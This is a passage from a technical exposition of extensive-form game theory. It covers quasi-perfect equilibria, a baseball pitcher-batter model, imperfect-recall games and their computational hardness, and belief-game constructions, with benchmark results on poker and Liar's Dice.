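Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who had implemented the sequence-form program in 1997, criticized Nash equilibrium for allowing poor choices after an opponent's mistake. In their example, which Miltersen and Sørensen quote, a player is sure to win $1 when the opponent makes a mistake that offers an immediate $10,000. A strategy that ignores the mistake and collects the $1 still counts as optimal.

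Miltersen and Sørensen remove such behavior by requiring every sequence σ of |σ| moves to have probability at least ε^|σ|. This adds only lower bounds to the linear program or the complementarity problem. As ε goes to 0, the behavior strategies approach a quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which each player responds well at every information set, allowing for small mistakes by others but not for the player's own future mistakes.

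In the variant of the worked game where L pays 15, any y(p) between ½ and 1 is optimal for player 2. With the lower bounds, player 1 must play R with probability ε. The players then face the same choices at 1b and 2a as in the original game, so U has probability 2/3 and p has probability 5/6 for every small ε. In the limit, x(R) and x(RU) both go to 0, so player 1's plan no longer determines the probability of U. The algorithm therefore computes β(U) = x(RU)/x(R) as a formula in ε and takes the limit afterwards. Using a small number for ε would be risky, because with ε = 0.001 a sequence of ten moves would have the bound 10⁻³⁰, far below the precision of ordinary solvers.

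The rule from the section on constraints, x(σ(I)a) ≥ ε · x(σ(I)), looks similar to the bound ε^|σ| but has a different effect. Miltersen and Sørensen compare the two in a one-player game where the player chooses L or R and, after R, chooses l or r. Only R followed by r is bad. Under the rule, playing R more often also makes the mistake r more likely, so the player avoids R. Under the bound, the sequence Rr needs a probability of only ε² however often the player plays R, so R is as good as L. Jean-François Mertens constructed a two-player voting game in which every equilibrium where players guard against their own mistakes, as the rule makes them do, uses a weakly dominated strategy.

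Miltersen and Sørensen compute a quasi-perfect equilibrium in polynomial time by linear programming for zero-sum games, and use Lemke's algorithm for general payoffs. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, for the most part, the usual refinements are no harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

### An application: pitcher and batter

In *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel*, Ferrando and Kohn (2026) model one turn at bat as a zero-sum game. The pitcher chooses a fastball or a slower pitch and one of four target zones. Without seeing this choice, the batter decides whether to swing. Chance then determines one of seven results, with probabilities estimated from Major League data for April 2024. A ball or a strike usually leads to another pitch. The payoff is the change in the runs the batting team can expect in the rest of the half-inning, plus any runs that score immediately.

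Each player remembers all earlier pitches, so the game has perfect recall. It lasts at most six pitches, because the model leaves out foul balls after two strikes, which can prolong a turn indefinitely in real baseball. Each player still has 11,170,849 information sets, one for each history that is followed by another pitch. The pitcher has about 89 million sequences and the batter about 22 million.

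Ferrando and Kohn solved the linear programs for a smaller version with three kinds of pitch, a walk after three balls and a strikeout after two strikes. Each player has 769 information sets, which give the pitcher 2,308 sequences and the batter 1,539. The 31,530 leaves need only 4,614 payoff entries, since leaves that differ only in the last chance move share a pair of sequences. The pitcher has 3⁷⁶⁹ pure strategies, a number with 367 digits.

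In the full game, the probabilities of the results depend only on the current pitch and the batter's decision, so all histories with the same count of balls and strikes lead to the same continuation. Ferrando and Kohn prove that solving twelve small matrix games, one for each count, gives an exact equilibrium. The sequence form isn't strictly necessary under these assumptions, but it becomes necessary if the result also depends on earlier pitches, for example because the pitcher tires or the batter learns to expect a certain pitch.

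The shortcut also gives the loss from a poor choice. With a runner on third base, no outs, three balls and one strike, the worst of the three pitches loses the pitcher about 0.556 runs. Play reaches this count with probability 0.041, so the expected loss at the start of the turn is about 0.023 runs, the largest among the computed cases.

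## Games without perfect recall

A player's sequences of moves form a tree even if the player forgets, but an information set can then have several parent sequences. Such a set no longer has a single equation, and the program built from the sequences solves a different game. A game tree with eight leaves is enough to show this.

### Repeating a forgotten coin

Player 1 picks heads or tails (H or T) at information set J, forgets the pick, and then tries to repeat it (h or t) at information set K. Player 2 sees neither move and guesses the first pick. Player 1 receives 1 if the second pick matches the first and Player 2's guess does not, and 0 otherwise. The game is zero-sum.

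```
player 1 at J
├─ H: player 1 at K
│     ├─ h: player 2 guesses
│     │     ├─ heads: 0
│     │     └─ tails: 1
│     └─ t: player 2 guesses
│           ├─ heads: 0
│           └─ tails: 0
└─ T: player 1 at K
      ├─ h: player 2 guesses
      │     ├─ heads: 0
      │     └─ tails: 0
      └─ t: player 2 guesses
            ├─ heads: 1
            └─ tails: 0
```

The two nodes of K have the strings H and T, so player 1 fails the string test, as in the forgotten-action example.

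Let a be the probability of H, b the probability of h, and c the probability that player 2 guesses heads. The expected payoff is

ab(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − b)c.

Player 2 can limit this to the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). Their product is a(1 − a) · b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Player 1 secures 1/4 with a = b = ½.

Against any c, player 1 earns 1 − c with the plan Hh and c with the plan Tt. The larger of the two is at least ½, with equality at c = ½, so player 2 can hold player 1 to ½ but no lower.

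The game has no equilibrium in behavior strategies, because the payoff would have to be at least ½ for player 1's strategy to be a best response and at most ¼ for player 2's strategy to be one.

Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Player 1 tosses a coin before the game to choose between the plans Hh and Tt, player 2 guesses at random, and the payoff is ½. Nash's proof fails for behavior strategies because an average of best responses need not be a best response. Hh and Tt both earn ½ against the random guess, but the behavior strategy with the averaged probabilities earns ¼.

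Whether player 1 can use the mixed strategy depends on who player 1 is. A single person who remembers the result of the private coin toss at K also knows the pick, which contradicts the information set. If player 1 is a team of two, one who picks and one who repeats, they can agree on heads or tails before play starts.

### What the string-based program returns

Player 1 has seven strings instead of five: ∅, H, T, Hh, Ht, Th and Tt. A program that gives each string its own variable needs two equations for K:

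x(Hh) + x(Ht) = x(H), x(Th) + x(Tt) = x(T).

Together with x(H) + x(T) = 1, they reduce player 1's problem to maximizing v subject to v ≤ x(Hh) and v ≤ x(Tt). The solution is x(Hh) = x(Tt) = ½ with v = ½. Dividing by the parent's weight gives β(h) = 1 after H and β(h) = 0 after T, so the solution requires player 1 to play differently at two nodes of the same information set.

This result shows that the program has solved the game in which player 1 remembers the pick. A player who forgets the pick and plays h with its overall frequency of ½ secures only ¼, half the computed value.

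If the solution prescribes the same probabilities at all nodes of each information set, the forgetful player can use it, and it is optimal because forgetting can never raise the payoff that player 1 can secure. Conflicting probabilities suggest that forgetting may lower this payoff but do not prove it, since the program may have another optimal solution without the conflict.

Naming sequences by their last pair hides the error. The program then has one variable x(h) for both Hh and Th, and the row for K has two entries of −1:

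x(h) + x(t) − x(H) − x(T) = 0.

The payoff matrix assigns the win after Hh to x(h), whatever player 1 picked first. The program again returns ½, with x(h) = x(t) = ½, and x(H) can take any value. If player 1 sets x(H) = 1, they always pick heads, so player 2 guesses heads every time and player 1 earns 0.

A correct system for behavior strategies needs one more equation,

x(Hh) · x(Tt) = x(Ht) · x(Th),

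because both sides equal a(1 − a)b(1 − b). The plans Hh and Tt satisfy it, but their average has ¼ on the left and 0 on the right. The set of behavior strategies is no longer convex, so linear constraints cannot describe it.

Without perfect recall, whole-number payoffs can lead to irrational solutions, as Koller and Megiddo pointed out in 1992. Suppose a win after tails pays 2 instead of 1. Player 1 then maximizes the smaller of ab and 2(1 − a)(1 − b). The optimum is a = b = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, which guarantees an expected payoff of 6 − 4√2 ≈ 0.343. A linear program with rational data cannot have an irrational optimal value.

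### How hard the problem becomes

Koller and Megiddo proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. Researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

The difficulty arises even without an opponent. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that goes back to Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern. The proof uses a logical formula made of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its three conditions on true-or-false variables holds. Chance picks a clause and one of its three variables. The first teammate sees only the variable and assigns it a value. The second sees only the clause and names one of its variables. The team wins if the second teammate names the variable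 that chance picked and the assigned value makes the clause true.

The first teammate's pure strategies are the assignments of values to all variables. Given an assignment, the second teammate does best to name a variable that makes the clause true. That variable matches chance's pick a third of the time, so the team wins with probability 1/3 times the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies. An algorithm that quickly computed the team's best strategy could also quickly decide whether the formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem.

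Checking a proposed strategy is hard as well. With perfect recall, a vector of weights comes from a mixed strategy exactly if it is non-negative and satisfies Ex = e. Without perfect recall, deciding this can require coloring a graph with three colors so that neighboring vertices differ, another NP-complete problem. Let chance either show two teammates the same vertex or show each of them one end of an edge. Each names a color without hearing the other. Now consider these weights:

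- If both see the same vertex, each of the three matching pairs of colors has weight 1/3, and every other pair has weight 0.
- If they see the two ends of an edge, each of the six pairs of different colors has weight 1/6, and the matching pairs have weight 0.

The weights satisfy all the string equations for every graph. Each teammate also names each color with probability 1/3 at each vertex, so comparing nodes within an information set reveals no conflict in the first teammate's play. Yet a mixed strategy with these weights exists only if the graph has a valid coloring, because every joint plan that the team draws with positive probability must give both teammates the same color at each vertex and different colors at the ends of each edge. Conversely, if the graph has a valid coloring, the team can permute the three colors at random before play, which produces exactly these weights.

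Carminati and colleagues classify the problem of deciding whether player 1 can secure a given payoff, up to a small error in the case of behavior strategies. They assume that all nodes of an information set lie at the same depth in the tree:

| Who forgets | Mixed strategies | Behavior strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 only | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Both players | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

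A problem in Δ₂ᵖ can be solved in polynomial time with a subroutine for NP problems. A problem in Σ₂ᵖ is to decide whether some choice succeeds against every possible reply. Σ₂ᵖ contains all of Δ₂ᵖ and probably harder problems as well.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) adds that deciding whether a game with several forgetful players has a Nash equilibrium in behavior strategies is itself computationally hard.

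### Why study forgetful players

A player with imperfect recall often represents a whole team, such as Bridge partners, colluding poker players or the guards of a security patrol. Conversely, Carminati and colleagues note that assigning each of a forgetful player's information sets to a different teammate turns any two-player zero-sum game with imperfect recall into a team game.

In a team's mixed strategy, the teammates draw a joint plan together before play, whereas in a behavior strategy each of them randomizes privately. Carminati and colleagues illustrate the difference with a signaling game. Chance draws a bit, and the first teammate sees it and publicly announces a bit. The second teammate and the opponent then each guess the original bit. The team receives 1 if its guess is right and the opponent's is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

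The team can secure only −½ with private randomization. If the teammates first toss a coin to decide whether the announcement will be true or inverted, the second teammate always knows the bit and the opponent learns nothing, so the value rises to 0.

Modelers of large games also introduce forgetting on purpose. They shrink a game by merging information sets, which is called abstraction. Suppose a poker program sorts its hands into 10 strength classes in each of four betting rounds. With perfect recall it must distinguish 10⁴ = 10,000 class histories in the last round, but only 10 if it keeps just the current class.

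The most important consequence of imperfect recall, according to *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014), is that a player's own earlier moves can change how likely the different nodes of an information set are. The regret guarantee of CFR, which relies on each information set having one parent sequence, can then fail. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) describes a class of well-formed games in which the guarantee still holds, because CFR produces the same strategies as in a version of the game with perfect recall.

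*Imperfect-Recall Games* mentions a further case, an artificial agent that runs in several copies, none of which knows what another has just learned.

### Letting the player remember

The simplest remedy is to split the player's information sets until the player has perfect recall. The sequence form works as usual in the resulting game, called a perfect-recall refinement of the original, but the payoff the player can guarantee may change.

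In the coin game, splitting K in two raises the payoff that player 1 can secure with behavior strategies from ¼ to ½. The value in mixed strategies stays at ½ because no pure strategy reaches both nodes of K. A pure strategy that chooses H never reaches the node after T, so its move there doesn't affect the payoff.

The change is larger in a game where chance tosses a coin and the player sees the result, then makes a choice that affects nothing. The player then forgets both and must name the result of the toss. No mixed strategy succeeds more than half the time. After the split, the player always succeeds, so the string-based program returns 1. If the player is a team in which one member sees the coin and the other names it, achieving this value requires communication that the rules forbid, so the value of the refinement is only an upper bound on what the team can achieve.

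### Forgetting only one's own actions

The coin game belongs to a milder class called A-loss recall. In this class, for any two nodes in the same information set, the player's strings are either equal or first differ in two actions at the same earlier information set. The player may forget which action they took at that earlier set, but not that they acted there. At K, the strings (J, H) and (J, T) meet this condition. In the game of naming the toss, the first actions that differ belong to different information sets, a failure that *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) calls signal loss.

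A-loss recall causes no difficulty for mixed strategies. Inflation repeatedly splits information sets into two parts that no pure strategy can both reach, until no such split remains. This does not change what the player can achieve with mixed strategies. Carminati and colleagues describe the games with A-loss recall as those that inflation turns into games with perfect recall, so the ordinary sequence-form program applies after inflation.

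For behavior strategies, the complexity of computing a max-min strategy depends on which player forgets. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) summarizes the known results. If player 1 has perfect recall and player 2 has A-loss recall, player 1 can compute a max-min strategy in polynomial time. If the roles are reversed, as in the coin game, the problem is NP-hard. It is harder because a player 1 who forgets has to randomize, which brings back the products of probabilities, whereas player 2 only has to respond and always has a pure best response.

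Some games without A-loss recall gain it when the order of moves is changed. In an example from Gimbert and colleagues, a team of two players, Alice and Bob, faces a die with the faces 0, 1 and 2. Each player shows heads or tails, and the team wins if the sides match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. Alice cannot distinguish 0 from 1 but recognizes 2, and Bob sees nothing. If Alice moves first, the team's sequences leading to Bob's information set begin at two different information sets of Alice's, so the team has signal loss. Because Bob sees nothing, he can equally well move first. Within each of Alice's information sets, the team's sequences then differ only in Bob's action, so the game has A-loss recall.

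The swap leaves the payoff function unchanged, since each leaf still contributes the same product of probabilities. Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a reordering, if one exists, in time linear in the size of the tree. It looks for an information set that occurs on every path, moves it to the top, and repeats the search in what remains below each action. If several information sets qualify, any of them will do.

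If Bob sees Alice's coin but not the die, no reordering works. One can still insert extra choices. Suppose a leaf contributes the product β(a)β(c), and let d and d′ be the two actions at a third information set. Their probabilities add up to 1, so

β(a)β(c) = β(a)β(c)β(d) + β(a)β(c)β(d′).

Two leaves in a new tree can thus replace one leaf in the old tree. Gimbert and colleagues use this identity to convert every game without absent-mindedness into an equivalent game with A-loss recall. In the simplest construction, the player passes through all information sets in a fixed order and never learns anything. Each leaf of this tree corresponds to one pure strategy, so the tree grows as fast as the normal form.

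Smaller conversions often exist, and Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest. For the version of the die game in which Bob sees Alice's coin, the converted tree grows only quadratically with the number of faces. In the worst case, exponential growth is unavoidable, since they construct games with on the order of n² leaves whose smallest equivalent has on the order of 2ⁿ leaves.

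### A coordinator who never forgets

Carminati and colleagues turn a game with forgetful players into an equivalent one with perfect recall, which they call the belief game. A coordinator replaces each forgetful player. The coordinator knows only what the player will never forget, and gives instructions for every situation the player might be in. The signaling game shows the steps:

1. The coordinator does not see the bit. The nodes after bit 0 and bit 1 belong together, because the second teammate will later be unable to tell their successors apart. Such a connected set of possible nodes is a belief.
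2. The coordinator chooses a prescription, meaning one action for each information set that the belief touches. Here there are four: announce the truth, announce the opposite, always announce 0, or always announce 1.
3. The first teammate carries out the part that fits the actual bit. The coordinator discards all nodes that the prescription rules out and splits the rest into connected sets.
4. The coordinator observes which of these sets contains the current node. After "announce the truth" and an announcement of 0, the only remaining possibility is that the bit is 0. After "always announce 0", both bits remain possible.

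The belief game labels the coordinator's information sets with the whole history of beliefs and prescriptions, so the coordinator has perfect recall. Carminati and colleagues prove that the reduced pure strategies of the two games correspond one to one and give the same payoffs. The teammates draw one of the coordinator's pure strategies before play and each follows it independently, so they do not have to communicate during the game.

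In the coin game, the coordinator picks H or T and from then on knows which node of K is possible. The belief game is therefore the refinement with seven strings, which is why the string-based program found the correct value for mixed strategies there.

### The size of the new game

The size of the belief game depends on the largest number b of actions at any node, the depth d of the tree, and the information complexity k. An information set on a path counts as remembered if a later information set on that path reveals that the player was there and which action the player took. k is the largest number of unremembered information sets, including the current one, that the coordinator may have to consider at once. It is 2 in the coin game and 3 in the signaling game. In four-player Texas Hold'em with two teams of two, each player can hold 1,326 pairs of cards, so k is at most 2,652.

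The belief game has at most b^(2kd+d) nodes, and Carminati and colleagues construct games for which it has at least b^(2k(d−4)). Much of this size is repetition. Once the coordinator holds a certain belief, the prescriptions that led to it no longer matter, so all decision points with the same belief can share one copy. This produces a directed acyclic graph, a structure like a tree in which branches can rejoin. Its constraints generalize those of the sequence form:

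Σ x(p) = Σ x(s, a),

where the left sum runs over the parents p of a decision point s, and the right sum over the prescriptions a available there. The faulty program for the coin game also added up two parents. It failed because the later payoff depended on which parent came first. In the graph, decision points merge only if the same nodes of the original game remain possible, so the payoffs from there on cannot depend on the route.

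For a game with N nodes, each player's graph has at most N(b + 1)^(k+1) edges. With b = 2, k = 4 and d = 10, the bound is 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, nodes for the belief game and below 500,000 edges for the graph. Carminati and colleagues build the graph directly from the original game and run a version of CFR on it, in which each round takes time proportional to the number of edges.

The exponential dependence on k seems unavoidable, as does some dependence on b. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm runs in polynomial time multiplied by a factor that depends on k alone. The proof uses a game in which two teammates privately receive numbers from 1 to m and each name a vertex of a graph. They must name the same vertex if their numbers are equal and neighboring vertices if their numbers differ. The team can win with certainty only if the graph contains m vertices all connected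 to one another. But if players always remember their own actions and when they took them, the factor involving b shrinks to 3ᵏ times a logarithm of the number of actions.

### When the graph pays off

Carminati and colleagues compared their method with column generation, which starts with a few joint plans for the team and repeatedly adds a best response, computed by integer programming. In these games a team of two faces one opponent. The times are for a precision of 10⁻⁴, and the first time for the graph is the time needed to build it:

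| Game | Nodes | k | Nodes of the belief game | Edges of the team's graph | Graph: build + solve | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 617,929,873 | 15,564,765 | 66 s + 32 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | not computed | not computed | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 3 suits, 1 bet | 98,606 | 10 | 1,833,113,016 | 3,486,091 | 16 s + 5 s | 28 min |
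| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 3 suits, 5 bets | 1,299,005 | 4 | 178,141,285 | 4,183,685 | 18 s + 25 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | not computed | 13,749,608 | 63 s + 88 s | 3 h 19 min |

The number of nodes is a poor guide to how hard a game is to solve. Kuhn poker with 12 ranks has a small tree but many possible private cards, and its graph did not fit into 60 gigabytes of memory. The second Leduc game has about 40 times as many nodes but only a few private cards, and the graph method solved it in under a minute. It therefore helps to estimate k before choosing a method. Column generation is preferable when teammates hold a lot of private information and the tree is shallow.

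The construction requires all nodes of an information set to lie at the same depth, which excludes absent-mindedness. For absent-minded players, mixed strategies cannot produce every outcome distribution that behavior strategies can. The absent-minded driver has only two pure strategies, always exit or always continue, so no mixture of them makes him leave at the second exit. A driver who tosses a coin at each exit leaves at the second with probability ¼.
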